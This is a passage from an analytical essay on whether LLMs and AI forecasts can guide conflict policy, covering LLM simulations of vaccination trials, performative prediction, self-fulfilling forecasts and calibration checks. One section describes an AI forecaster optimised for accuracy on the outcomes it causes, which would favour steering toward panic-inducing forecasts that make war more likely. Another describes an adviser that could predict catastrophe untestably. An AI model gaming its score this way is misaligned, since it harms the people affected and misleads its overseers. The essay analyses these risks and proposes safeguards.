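The team fine-tuned (further trained) four LLMs on 87,680 records from related vaccination experiments and surveys. Their predictions for the effect of the Swedish payment were 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points. The team also tested models without fine-tuning, models fine-tuned on a pilot (a fifth of the trial's participants), and models fine-tuned on the related studies and then the pilot. This table gives the typical error in the predicted effects across all the treatments in each trial.

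| Forecast | Sweden (points) | Ghana (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| The pilot's own estimates, without an LLM | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Four LLMs as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| Tuned on related studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Tuned on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Tuned on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |

The models tuned on related studies were far too sensitive to wording. In three of the four models, the text describing the treatment accounted for 61–72% of the variation in predictions, whereas the actual treatments accounted for 0.2% of the variation in who got vaccinated. The models could hardly have learned the effect of cash from the tuning data, because only two of the cash incentives in it came with records of behaviour. One raised vaccination by 1 point, and a labelling error made the other appear to lower it by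 14.

The results looked much better after tuning on the pilot. The simulated vaccination rates were mostly within sampling error of the real ones, and in Sweden the models could partly predict which individuals would get vaccinated. But a simple regression using four survey questions about attitudes to vaccines predicted this about as well. The models' estimates of the treatment effects mostly matched the pilot's, including its errors. In the Swedish pilot, the vaccination rate was 1.6 percentage points higher with the payment, and the tuned models' estimates of the effect ranged from 1.6 to 2.8 points.

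A simulation can thus match how people behave without capturing how an intervention would change their behaviour. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues found that tuning models on 210 experiments made the distribution of simulated answers in new studies closer to that of real answers. That is progress, but it measures how closely the simulated answers resemble real ones, not how accurately the models predict an intervention's effects.

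Two models seemed to do well without the pilot. GPT-4o, as released, put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points. The published paper reports that figure for the whole trial, whereas the effect in the test group was 4.7 points, so GPT-4o may have reproduced it from its training data. Qwen3 32B came within 3 points of the effect of the smaller cash offer in Ghana, but its developers also trained it after the results were public. Training on a paper doesn't guarantee recall, though, since OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the Swedish results even though its training data contained the paper.

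The study is better evidence against the models tuned on related studies than against those tuned on the pilot. Batistoni and colleagues calculated that sampling noise in the test group could produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, even for a forecaster who knew the true effects. The pilot-tuned models' errors were below those limits, but so were the errors of the forecast of no effect. The two trials are too small to show whether these models have any skill.

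### Groups that decide on foreign policy

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in subject to the ministry's work. It repeated experiments that other researchers had published in 2022, with GPT-4o playing the participants. The experiments tested three biases that can make leaders more hawkish: taking more risks when a choice is about losses, seeing a deadly incident as deliberate, and disliking a proposal more when it comes from an adversary. Some groups decided as equals, while others advised a leader who made the final choice.

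The simulated groups moved in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. This is suggestive, but random guessing would do at least as well about 11% of the time. The comparisons also don't test prediction, because the human results were public long before OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

The simulations estimated effect sizes poorly. Estimates from a quarter of the human participants had an average error of 0.086 on the experiments' own scales, and adding GPT-4o's predictions in the best way reduced the error only to 0.085. When the human sample over-represented some groups, adding the predictions improved the estimate in only 41% of cases.

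GPT-4o was no better at predicting who would respond most. Zhu and colleagues compared human and simulated results for 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic. In 91 of them, neither set of results showed a significant difference, and in the other 17, only one did. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in a test on 154 psychology experiments cited in *The AI interviewer*, where it reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that LLM "digital twins" of specific people don't yet replicate those people's views.

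This weakness matters for advice on conflicts because the right decision often depends on an interaction, as it did with the Afghan village projects. An LLM that predicts the average effect correctly but misses the interaction could recommend a programme in the wrong places.

Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to decide which treatments to test on people. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), data scientists from universities and technology companies, suggest a useful safeguard. They would also test a random sample of the ideas the model rejects, since otherwise nobody would find out whether it had rejected good ones.

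### Why the results differ

Astra's success and the wild estimates for the Swedish payment are compatible, because the studies gave LLMs different tasks. Vivalt asked for the effect itself. To answer, an LLM can draw on what it has learned about similar programmes, for example that small payments usually change behaviour by a few points. In a simulation, the LLM predicts one group's behaviour with the payment and another group's without it, and the researchers subtract the second prediction from the first. If the wording of the offer raises the first prediction from 30% to 75%, the estimated effect is 45 points, and the procedure has no step for checking whether that is plausible.

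Simulation seems to work better when the intervention is a text and the outcome is an answer to a question, as in most of the experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues used. The LLM can then be given the same text as the participants. A villager's decision to get vaccinated also depends on things the prompt leaves out, such as what the neighbours are doing. In Ghana, vaccination rates varied so much between villages that the pilot-tuned models mostly learned which pilot villages had high rates, which was of little use for predicting rates elsewhere.

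The two studies also used different models. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o from May 2024 and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and took each model's immediate answer. Vivalt used much newer and larger models and let them reason at length. Newer models seem to predict better, since GPT-5.1's mean squared error on the newest papers was about 40% higher than Astra's. But neither study tried the other's method, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from how they were used. Having Astra both forecast the effects and simulate the participants in the same new trials would separate the two explanations.

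An average over many studies can also look good when single forecasts are too inaccurate to use. About three-quarters of the Swedish participants got vaccinated, which makes the standard deviation about 43 percentage points. Astra's median error would then be about 2 points and its mean error about 4, almost as large as the payment's effect. Most of the other Swedish treatments had almost no effect, and a typical effect in that trial was only about a quarter as large as in Vivalt's papers, which made "no effect" an unusually hard forecast to beat.

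### From individuals to a whole country

The papers in Vivalt's study tested interventions such as coaching for job seekers, AI tutoring in Sierra Leone, savings schemes in Kenya and news subscriptions in Brazil. None was about peacekeeping or a peace agreement. The closest to the subject of war was an experiment on how information affects perceptions of corruption in Ukraine. Of the 39 papers that qualified at first, 37 used some form of randomisation. The other two evaluated real policies, a ban on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Two papers are too few to show whether forecasts are as accurate for policies as for trials.

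Most of these interventions affected people who had little influence on one another. When a programme covers everyone, its effect can be quite different from the trial result, even if the trial and the forecast were both correct. Suppose a town has 1,000 job seekers and 300 vacancies, which will all be filled with or without coaching. A trial coaches 100 people, and 40 of them find work, compared with 260 of the other 900. The measured effect is 11 percentage points. But if the government coaches all 1,000 job seekers, still only 300 find work. A government that relied on an AI system's perfect prediction of the trial would greatly overestimate what a national programme would achieve. A vaccine trial can instead understate the effect of a national campaign, which also protects people who never got the vaccine.

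In a conflict, armed groups may also attack the intervention, as insurgents did in the Philippines. They may ignore a small pilot but may well attack a national programme that threatens their support. A forecast based on the pilot's plan would probably leave out those attacks.

AI forecasts are also harder to test on larger interventions because there are fewer of them. The Ghanaian trial assigned whole villages to a video, and its test group had 137 villages with complete data. The larger cash offer appeared to raise vaccination by 11 points in that group, but the effect fell to about zero when Batistoni and colleagues added data from another fifth of the trial. If the measured effect is this uncertain with more than a hundred villages, a few dozen peacekeeping missions, none assigned at random, can't show whether an AI system predicts their effects well.

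Nobody has shown that Astra's accuracy carries over to peacekeeping, and the differences between a coaching programme and a military mission give good reason to doubt it. If it did, Astra's forecasts would be valuable. The standard deviation of an outcome as uncertain as the return of war in a hard case is about 50 percentage points, so a typical error would be about 6 points, compared with an effect of 20 points in the hard cases of the invented peacekeeping example.

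A ministry can still use such forecasts for the parts of a peace plan that resemble the trials. These might include cash for former fighters, job training, therapy or radio messages. For each part, a direct forecast with a range is a reasonable starting estimate, especially where no trial exists. Adding up those estimates would not give the plan's effect on the risk of war, because the parts affect one another and the armed groups may react to all of them.

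To measure how quickly accuracy declines as interventions get larger, researchers could repeat Vivalt's test on new trials in countries with recent conflicts, and compare trials that treat individuals with those that treat whole villages or districts. They would first have to subtract the sampling noise, since forecasts of trials with fewer units have larger errors, whoever makes them. If AI forecasts were much worse for districts than for individuals, a ministry would have a strong reason not to rely on them for interventions that affect a whole country.

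## How acting on a forecast changes the outcome and the record

An AI system's forecast of a trial's result can't affect what the participants do, because they never see it. But governments, investors and armed groups may all react to a forecast of war.

A forecast defeats itself if it leads people to prevent what it predicts. If a warning brings mediators to a country and they stop a war, the warning looks like a false alarm. A forecast fulfils itself if it helps to cause what it predicts. Investors may leave a country after reading that it is at risk of war, and the lost jobs may make it easier for rebels to recruit. Or the government may respond to a warning by buying weapons and frighten a neighbour into doing the same.

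*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives four conditions for a prediction to be self-fulfilling. People must find it credible and use it, the outcome must be sensitive to how they use it, and the outcome must then occur. Some predictions meet all four but change only how the outcome comes about. For example, a forecast of war may set off an investors' panic that starts the war, when a coup would have started it anyway. The forecast did no harm, but an analyst studying the war would learn the wrong lesson about its cause.

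A third problem affects how violence is measured. If a donor rewards local officials for a fall in attacks, the officials have a reason to report fewer attacks, so the record can improve even if nobody is safer.

### A case with no correct forecast

Suppose 100 countries each have a 30% risk of war. A government acts wherever the forecast is 20% or more, and its action halves the risk. Each year, an analyst retrains the model on the previous year's record.

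| Year | Forecast | Does the government act? | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 15 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 30 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 15 |

The first forecast was correct about what would happen without action, but it looks twice as high as it should have been because only 15 wars occurred. The retrained model gives 15%, so the government stops acting, 30 wars follow, and the cycle repeats. No forecast matches the outcome it produces, because a forecast of 20% or more leads to 15 wars and a lower one leads to 30.

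Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of problem its formal treatment. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts, because people act on it. Let θ stand for the model's settings, which in this example are just the one forecast. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes once people use that model, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be the model's error on an outcome Z, such as the squared difference in the Brier score. The model's performative risk is its average error on the outcomes it helps to produce:

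PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model fits those outcomes better:

θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over all θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on the data recorded while it was in use would produce the same model. The example has no stable model, and Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar example in which the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever as the model is retrained.

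A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk, and it need not be stable. In the example, the optimal forecast is 20%, the lowest that makes the government act, and so the closest to the 15% risk that results. Its Brier score is 0.13, compared with 0.15 for a forecast of 30%. A forecaster who wanted the best score would therefore have a reason to announce 20%, even though nobody believes that is the risk with or without action.

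### When retraining works

The sharp threshold causes the trouble here. Suppose instead that the government does a little more for each rise in the forecast, so that every 10 points on the forecast take 5 points off the risk:

risk = 30% − ½ × forecast

A forecast of 20% now produces a risk of 20%, so it is stable. Repeated retraining also converges on 20%. If the first forecast is 30%, the next four are 15%, 22.5%, 18.8% and 20.6%, each half as far from 20% as the one before.

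Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The error must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least at some minimum rate γ as the model moves away from its best setting. It must be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. And the outcomes must not react too strongly to the model. If a change of one unit in θ moves the distribution of outcomes by at most ε, the condition is

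ε < γ/β

For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so a one-point change in the forecast must change the risk by less than one point. If raising the forecast by 10 points lowered the risk by 15, the swings would grow with each retraining. Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions does not hold.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining on data from several earlier versions of a model converges in more cases than retraining on data from only the latest version. In the threshold example, which the standard theory doesn't cover, averaging all past years would bring the forecast close to 20%. But the forecast would keep crossing the threshold, and the government would fail to act in about one year out of three.

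The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes many other variants of retraining, including some that protect under-represented groups. But stability is a strange goal for a ministry. With the gradual response, the stable forecast of 20% is followed by 20 wars, while a forecast of 30% is followed by only 15, even though it looks far too high.

### Can a public forecast come true?

Economists argued about this long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon showed that his conclusion did not follow. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, both running from 0 to 1, a line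 with no jumps must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. A forecast at that point comes true after publication. The proof does not apply to the example because the government's threshold puts a jump in the line.

Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it or that people would like the result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist in a model of a whole economy, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data.

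*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may randomise can always get around the jump, in a sense. In the example, the forecaster would give 67 countries picked at random a forecast of 20% and the other 33 a forecast of 19.9%. The first group gets help and has about 10 wars, and the second gets none and also has about 10. That makes about 20 wars in 100 countries, so the forecasts are calibrated under any check that treats 19.9% and 20% as practically the same. Perdomo points out that such forecasts may be worthless. In this example, they carry no information about which countries will have a war, and they leave a third of the countries, chosen at random, without help.

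The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when they expect a different policy. For instance, a past link between inflation and unemployment may disappear once a government tries to exploit it. The war example above assumes that the government's action continues to halve the risk. Suppose the government announces that any country with a forecast of 20% or more will receive mediators and aid. Local leaders might then threaten violence to attract the aid, raising the risk without action from 30% to 40%. Even if action still halved the risk, there would be 20 wars instead of 15. An AI adviser would miss this increase if it had learned the effect of aid from years in which nobody expected it.

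### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Self-fulfilling forecasts can have the opposite problem of too many correct answers. Suppose a country's risk of war is 10%, but investors leave if the forecast is 20% or more, and their departure raises the risk to 30%. A forecast of either 10% or 30% would then be correct. If the model starts at 30%, every new year of data will confirm it, although the forecast causes two-thirds of the wars. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the least accurate model available, as measured by performative risk.

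Rewarding accuracy after publication can make this worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (predicting the world as it is) from steering (moving the world to a state that is easier to predict). If a country has a 50% risk of war, the honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If a forecast of 90% would cause enough panic to raise the risk to 90%, its expected score would be 0.09. Optimising an AI system for its score on the outcomes it causes would therefore favour the 90% forecast, even though publishing it makes war more likely.

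*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proposes a training safeguard. In each round, the system treats the probability of the outcome as fixed and chooses the forecast that best matches it, then repeats the process with the probability that results from that forecast. If the forecasts settle, the final one is honest, and the system has not chosen among the possible outcomes to serve a goal. The outcome still depends on the starting point, so a country could get a bad one by accident.

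A model can do harm while its scores improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only those it expects to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would help. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model now separates short from long survivors better than before.

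The same thing could happen with peacekeepers. In the invented peacekeeping example, missions reduce the risk from 60% to 40% in hard cases and from 20% to 10% in easy ones. Suppose there are 50 cases of each kind, and the model always ranks the hard cases above the easy ones.

| Change in policy | Wars before | Wars after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions everywhere, then only in easy cases | 25 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
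| Missions nowhere, then only in hard cases | 40 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

In the first row, a government short of money uses the model to find countries where a mission looks likely to succeed. Ten more wars occur, and the model's discrimination (AUC) improves. In the second, a government uses the model to find the countries in most danger and prevents ten wars, but the model seems to get worse. Reviewers who looked only at AUC would keep the harmful policy and drop the useful one.

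Calibration is no safer as a guide. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated once people use it, using it has achieved nothing, because either everyone gets the same treatment as before or the change in treatment makes no difference to those who receive it. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, and assumes that nothing else changes. The result probably carries over to conflict, though. If governments started to prevent wars because of a public forecast, the forecast should become too high in the places where they acted. A conflict model that stays well calibrated for years after governments start using it has probably not changed much.

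### Why many warnings lead to nothing

Most conflict forecasts may well lead to no action. Monnier, Benett and colleagues say in *Warning Without Response* that early-warning systems rarely prompt timely political action. Officials ask for more certainty before they act, current emergencies take up their attention, and nobody has agreed which signal should trigger which response. Sometimes they lack the people and money to respond. A system may also detect rising violence without showing its causes, so officials don't know what to do.

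Some of this reluctance is reasonable. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, calculate that catching 90% of civil-war onsets with their model would take about 12 warnings for each war. They estimate that waiting until a war has started, when targets are easier to pick, reduces the number of interventions per success from five to three. They regard that gain as too small to justify the delay, because wars are much harder to stop once they have begun. By their figures, early action uses resources better if it works more than about 1.7 times as often as late action.

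Officials also face uneven blame. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that a policymaker who acts on a warning that doesn't come true faces visible consequences. When acting on a warning prevents a war, that success is much harder to see.

The people who run these systems don't treat the problem as solved. *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, the Center on International Cooperation's September 2026 report on that year's Data for Peace conference, asks whether the field is "finally closing the gap between warning and action" and discusses the trust, accountability and political will that action would require. According to Uppsala University, a panel from the Danish Refugee Council at the conference started from the premise that warnings were becoming more credible and timely while humanitarian systems still struggled to act.

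Agreeing in advance how to act on a forecast seems a good way to overcome hesitation. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* describes how humanitarian agencies developed "anticipatory action", in which a forecast releases money for measures that everyone has already approved. The scheme that the UN's food agency is planning with the VIEWS team would work similarly. However, a fixed trigger is also the kind of threshold that left the 100 countries without a correct forecast. An agency that adopts one should expect its model to look less accurate afterwards, and should not retrain it on the new record without accounting for the effects of the action.

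### Police patrols and Vietnamese hamlets

Police forces that use predictive policing forecast where crime will happen from past crime records, then send patrols there. If the patrols deter crime, they make the forecasts wrong. But officers on patrol also record crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which makes the forecasts look right.

Suppose two districts have equal drug crime, but police happen to have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Forecasting software sends all patrols to the first district, where officers record five more offences each week. After ten weeks the records show 61 offences against 10, and the software appears to have found a hotspot. Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed this kind of runaway feedback loop mathematically in 2018. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland,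 California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

That was a simulation, and the loop is weaker for crimes that victims report themselves. In a Los Angeles field trial published in 2015, George Mohler and colleagues randomly assigned patrols to follow either an algorithm or a police analyst each day. They estimated that the algorithm's patrols reduced burglary and car crime by about 7%, while the analyst's had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had a commercial interest in the software. The two results are compatible because the simulation concerned what the police record, while the trial concerned crimes that people usually report.

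Conflict data could have the same recording problem, since counts of deaths depend heavily on news reports. If a warning brings journalists and monitors to a district, they will probably record deaths that would otherwise have been missed, and the warning will seem more accurate than it was.

From 1967, American officers advising local officials in South Vietnam rated the security of some 12,000 hamlets every month for the Hamlet Evaluation System, on a scale from A to E with a separate category for Viet Cong control. Commanders and politicians in Washington used the totals to judge whether the war was going well. The officers were grading progress for which they were partly responsible, and critics argued that this encouraged high marks. The size of the effect is hard to establish because the ratings were themselves the main measure of control. In a later version, officers answered more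 factual questions and a computer calculated the grade, which made the result harder to manipulate.

Some of the best evidence that a score can change a war comes from Vietnam. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found in 2018 that a computer had calculated a continuous security score for each hamlet and then rounded it to a whole grade, which American planners used when deciding where to bomb. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were therefore bombed more than nearly identical hamlets just above it. Dell and Querubin estimated that the bombing increased Viet Cong activity and weakened local government. A poor grade thus helped cause the insecurity it was meant to measure, and anyone who checked it against later events would have thought it accurate.

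### Have published forecasts changed conflicts?

The hamlet grades were secret assessments of current security, not public forecasts, so they don't show that a system like VIEWS has affected a war. Monnier and colleagues mention "a smattering of success stories" in prevention but don't measure the effect of any warning. They also cite an IMF estimate that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. Any such estimate depends on how many wars the spending prevents, and that number can't be worked out from a record of warnings.

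A convincing study would have to show that officials saw the forecast, that they did something they would not otherwise have done, and that this affected the violence. The first is difficult to show because the VIEWS team rarely hears how ministries use its work. The second is harder because a government that acts after a forecast may have been reacting to the same news reports that the model used.

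Forecasts have proved more useful for measuring the effects of other things, such as power-sharing agreements. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* reports an analysis that used forecasts to compare countries at similar risk, some of which had signed such agreements. Violence was 8% less frequent and 18% less intense after an agreement. As in the studies of peacekeeping, leaders who already wanted peace may account for part of the estimated effect.

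Publication could also give armed groups a reason to manipulate the data. UNSSC, the UN's staff college, warns that manipulated information can distort early warnings, but may also reveal what the people behind it want. A group that knew an aid trigger depended on reported incidents could invent some or hide its own.

### Keeping a record that can be scored

The easiest remedy is for a ministry to record, for each forecast, the date, who received it, what they had planned before they saw it, and what they then did. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, which discusses AI predictions that treatment is hopeless, suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and separating out cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or treated the patient despite an unfavourable one.

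Scoring only the cases without action can mislead, however, because governments act where they see the most danger. Suppose 200 districts have a 30% risk without action and another 100 have a 60% risk. A ministry acts in half of the first group and in 80% of the second. That leaves 100 lower-risk districts with 30 outbreaks and 20 higher-risk districts with 12, a rate of 35%. The true average risk without action is 40%. An analyst can correct this by dividing each group's outbreaks by its chance of being left alone:

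(30 ÷ 0.5 + 12 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 300 = 40%

The correction works if the chances are known and, within each group, the choice of districts was unrelated to their risk, but it fails if the minister picked them by instinct.

A second remedy is to issue two forecasts, one with action and one without. For each of the 100 countries, the model would give a 30% risk without action and 15% with it. Both forecasts remain correct whichever option the government chooses, as long as people react only to the action and not to the publication. The difference between them is the treatment effect the ministry needs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind for medical decisions.

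Only the forecast for the option the government chooses can be tested. If the government always acts on a high risk, an AI adviser can repeatedly predict catastrophe without action and never be shown wrong. Such an adviser could make any recommendation look successful. Testing the forecast of what happens without action requires some cases in which the government does not follow the advice, ideally chosen at random.

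van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of a deployed model. In medicine, some doctors would receive the predictions and others would not, and researchers would compare the patients' outcomes. A development agency could do the same with its district offices, giving half of them an AI system's warnings. This measures what the agency wants to know, which is whether having the forecasts leads to less violence. It would also capture any harm from false alarms. The offices without access would have to be unable to find the same forecasts online.

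There are too few countries for such a trial to compare whole countries. Reliably detecting a fall in risk from 30% to 15% would take about 120 countries in each group, and hardly any countries face a risk as high as 30% at any one time. Comparing districts is more practical, provided that the violence doesn't simply move from one district to another.

It would be wrong to withhold protection from people in immediate danger to improve a dataset. A lottery is easier to defend if nobody knows whether a measure helps, or if there is too little money for everyone who qualifies. If an agency can reach only 50 of 100 similar districts this year, drawing lots to decide which go first, as in the Afghan village trial, is at least as fair as letting an official choose. The agency could also limit the lottery to borderline forecasts, say between 15% and 25%, and act on every forecast above that range.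 People in the districts should have a say in the design, and the agency should stop the comparison early if one group is clearly suffering.

If even a limited lottery is unacceptable, the agency can instead act wherever the forecast crosses a fixed threshold. Researchers can then compare districts just above and just below the threshold, as they did with the Philippine municipalities and the Vietnamese hamlets. This needs many districts near the threshold. It also stops working if someone can alter a forecast to move a favoured district across, so the agency should save each forecast before any official can change it.

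## Checking AI advice for overconfidence

If a ministry saves every forecast before the outcome is known, it can check whether the stated probabilities match what happened. Suppose it has 200 forecasts from an AI adviser about whether a ceasefire will hold for a year, half giving a 90% chance and half a 10% chance. A reliability table compares these probabilities with how often the ceasefires in each group held.

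| Stated chance of holding | Forecasts | Ceasefires that should have held | Ceasefires that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 |

The adviser is overconfident in both rows, because the observed frequencies, 70% and 20%, are closer to 50% than the stated ones. If the ministry made no backup plan whenever the adviser said 90%, it would face 30 ceasefire collapses without a plan, when it had expected 10.

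Real forecasts rarely fall into two groups, so analysts sort them into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Wide bands can hide errors. In a 0–20% band, forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high may cancel out, so the band looks calibrated overall.

### What the Brier score is made of

The Brier score of these 200 forecasts is 0.21, but that number doesn't reveal how much of the error comes from overconfidence. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split it into three parts:

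Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. Here 90 of 200 ceasefires held, or 45%, so uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. A forecaster who said 45% every time would get this score.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, so miscalibration is (0.20² + 0.10²) ÷ 2 = 0.025.

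Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate ceasefires that hold from those that don't. It is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the overall 45%. Both groups are 25 points away, so resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625. The total is 0.2475 + 0.025 − 0.0625 = 0.21.

This adviser is overconfident but still useful, because its resolution is larger than its miscalibration. The ministry can correct the overconfidence without changing the AI system by reading every "90%" as 70% and every "10%" as 20%. If the pattern continued, this correction would improve the score to 0.185.

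Low resolution is a worse problem because recalibration can't fix it. In the conflict test by Nemkova and Indukuri, for example, Llama's Brier scores were about equal to the uncertainty term even after recalibration, so its probabilities contained almost no information about which cases would escalate.

### Too few cases to tell

A conflict adviser will rarely have a record of 200 comparable forecasts. Suppose it has given 50 forecasts of 10%. About 5 of those events should happen if it is calibrated, and about 10 if the true rate is 20%. But the count can vary widely by chance, and a result of 7 is about equally likely either way (11% if the true rate is 10%, and 9% if it is 20%).

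An analyst might call the adviser overconfident only if at least 10 of the 50 events happen. A calibrated adviser would fail this test 2.5% of the time. But an adviser that puts the risk at 10% when it is really 20% would pass 44% of the time. Catching such an adviser 90% of the time would take roughly 140 forecasts.

Forecasts of new wars are even harder to check because the probabilities are so low. Telling a true rate of 1% from 2% with the same reliability would take around 1,600 forecasts. These figures assume that the cases are independent. Fifty forecasts made by assessing the same five wars every month for ten months may contain little more information than five forecasts.

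A clean record over a few dozen cases is weak evidence of calibration, but a very bad record can show overconfidence much sooner. If an adviser gives ten events a 1% chance each and three of them happen, the ministry doesn't need more data to conclude that the adviser is overconfident.

### Ranges built from past errors

An analyst can use conformal prediction to build a range from the adviser's past errors instead of relying on the uncertainty it states. Suppose an AI system has made 99 forecasts of monthly deaths, and the analyst ranks them by the size of the error. If the 80th smallest error was 40 deaths, the analyst gives the next forecast a range of plus or minus 40. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged ranking, so there is an 80% chance that it is among the 80 smallest and the true toll falls within the range. This works even if the model is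 poor, because larger past errors produce a wider range.

Conformal prediction requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The months of a war aren't exchangeable, since deaths in May make deaths in June more likely. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) applied the method anyway in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*. They put each month in a country's history into one of four states.

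| State | Deaths the month before | Deaths this month |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | No | No |
| Escalation | No | Yes |
| War | Yes | Yes |
| De-escalation | Yes | No |

They then assumed that next month's state depends only on this month's. This lets an analyst cut a country's history into blocks that all begin with the same state and shuffle them. Shuffling changes the order of events but not how often each state follows another, so every shuffled history is as likely as the real one. To test a possible future, such as two months of peace followed by escalation, the method adds it to the end of the real history and compares that ending with the endings of the shuffled versions. It rejects the future if the ending looks too unusual. The remaining futures form the forecast, which should contain the true sequence in a chosen share of cases.

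Basarkar and colleagues tested this on 86 countries, using data up to December 2024 to forecast the next one to six months. The sets contained the true sequence about as often as intended at all six horizons. That is encouraging, but the test had a single starting date, and with 86 countries, chance alone could move the result for an 80% target by about 8 percentage points in either direction.

Basarkar and colleagues didn't score longer horizons, although they expect the method's advantage to grow at the 12 to 36 months that conflict forecasters often need. They illustrate this with 12-month forecasts for Ethiopia and the Central African Republic. Most sequences in the conformal sets ended in conflict, while most of those from a standard statistical method ended in peace. The researchers read the conformal result as a high chance of conflict. That seems a mistake, because every sequence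 in a set counts equally, however unlikely it is, so the share that ends in conflict isn't a probability.

A forecast can also meet its coverage target by including so many outcomes that a ministry could trust it and still learn almost nothing from it. Each month can be followed by only two states (a peaceful month by peace or escalation, for example), so there are 64 possible sequences over six months. In simulated data modelled on the real countries, a set meant to include the true sequence 95% of the time contained 50 of the 64 on average.

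The guarantee is also an average over countries. If events take an unexpected turn in a fifth of countries, the sets can miss the outcome in all of those countries and still reach 80% coverage. A ministry that cares mostly about unexpected turns should ask for a separate coverage figure for those cases.

The method does worst in countries at peace, where any war would be a new one. Basarkar and colleagues left out 105 countries, nearly all of which had seen little or no fighting since 1990. When they tried the method on Sweden, which had been at peace for all 420 months of data, the set included many sequences with fighting and looked much the same as one built from only six months of data. The standard method erred the other way, giving peace as the only possibility. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more sensible answer. After 420 peaceful months, it puts the chance that the next month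 is different at 1 in 422. But it treats every month alike, so it gives no warning when the danger rises.

### A perfect record that leaves the effect unknown

Suppose two AI advisers both give each of 100 countries about to receive peacekeepers a 30% chance of returning to war, and 30 of them do. The advisers' reliability tables are identical and perfect. But one adviser estimates that the rate would have been 50% without the missions, implying that they prevented 20 wars, while the other estimates that it would still have been 30%, implying that they prevented none.

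We couldn't tell them apart however many more forecasts we made for countries with missions, because nobody sees how those countries would have fared without a mission. Conformal prediction doesn't help either. It needs a list of past errors, and nobody can calculate the error in an estimated effect when only one of the two outcomes being compared can be observed.

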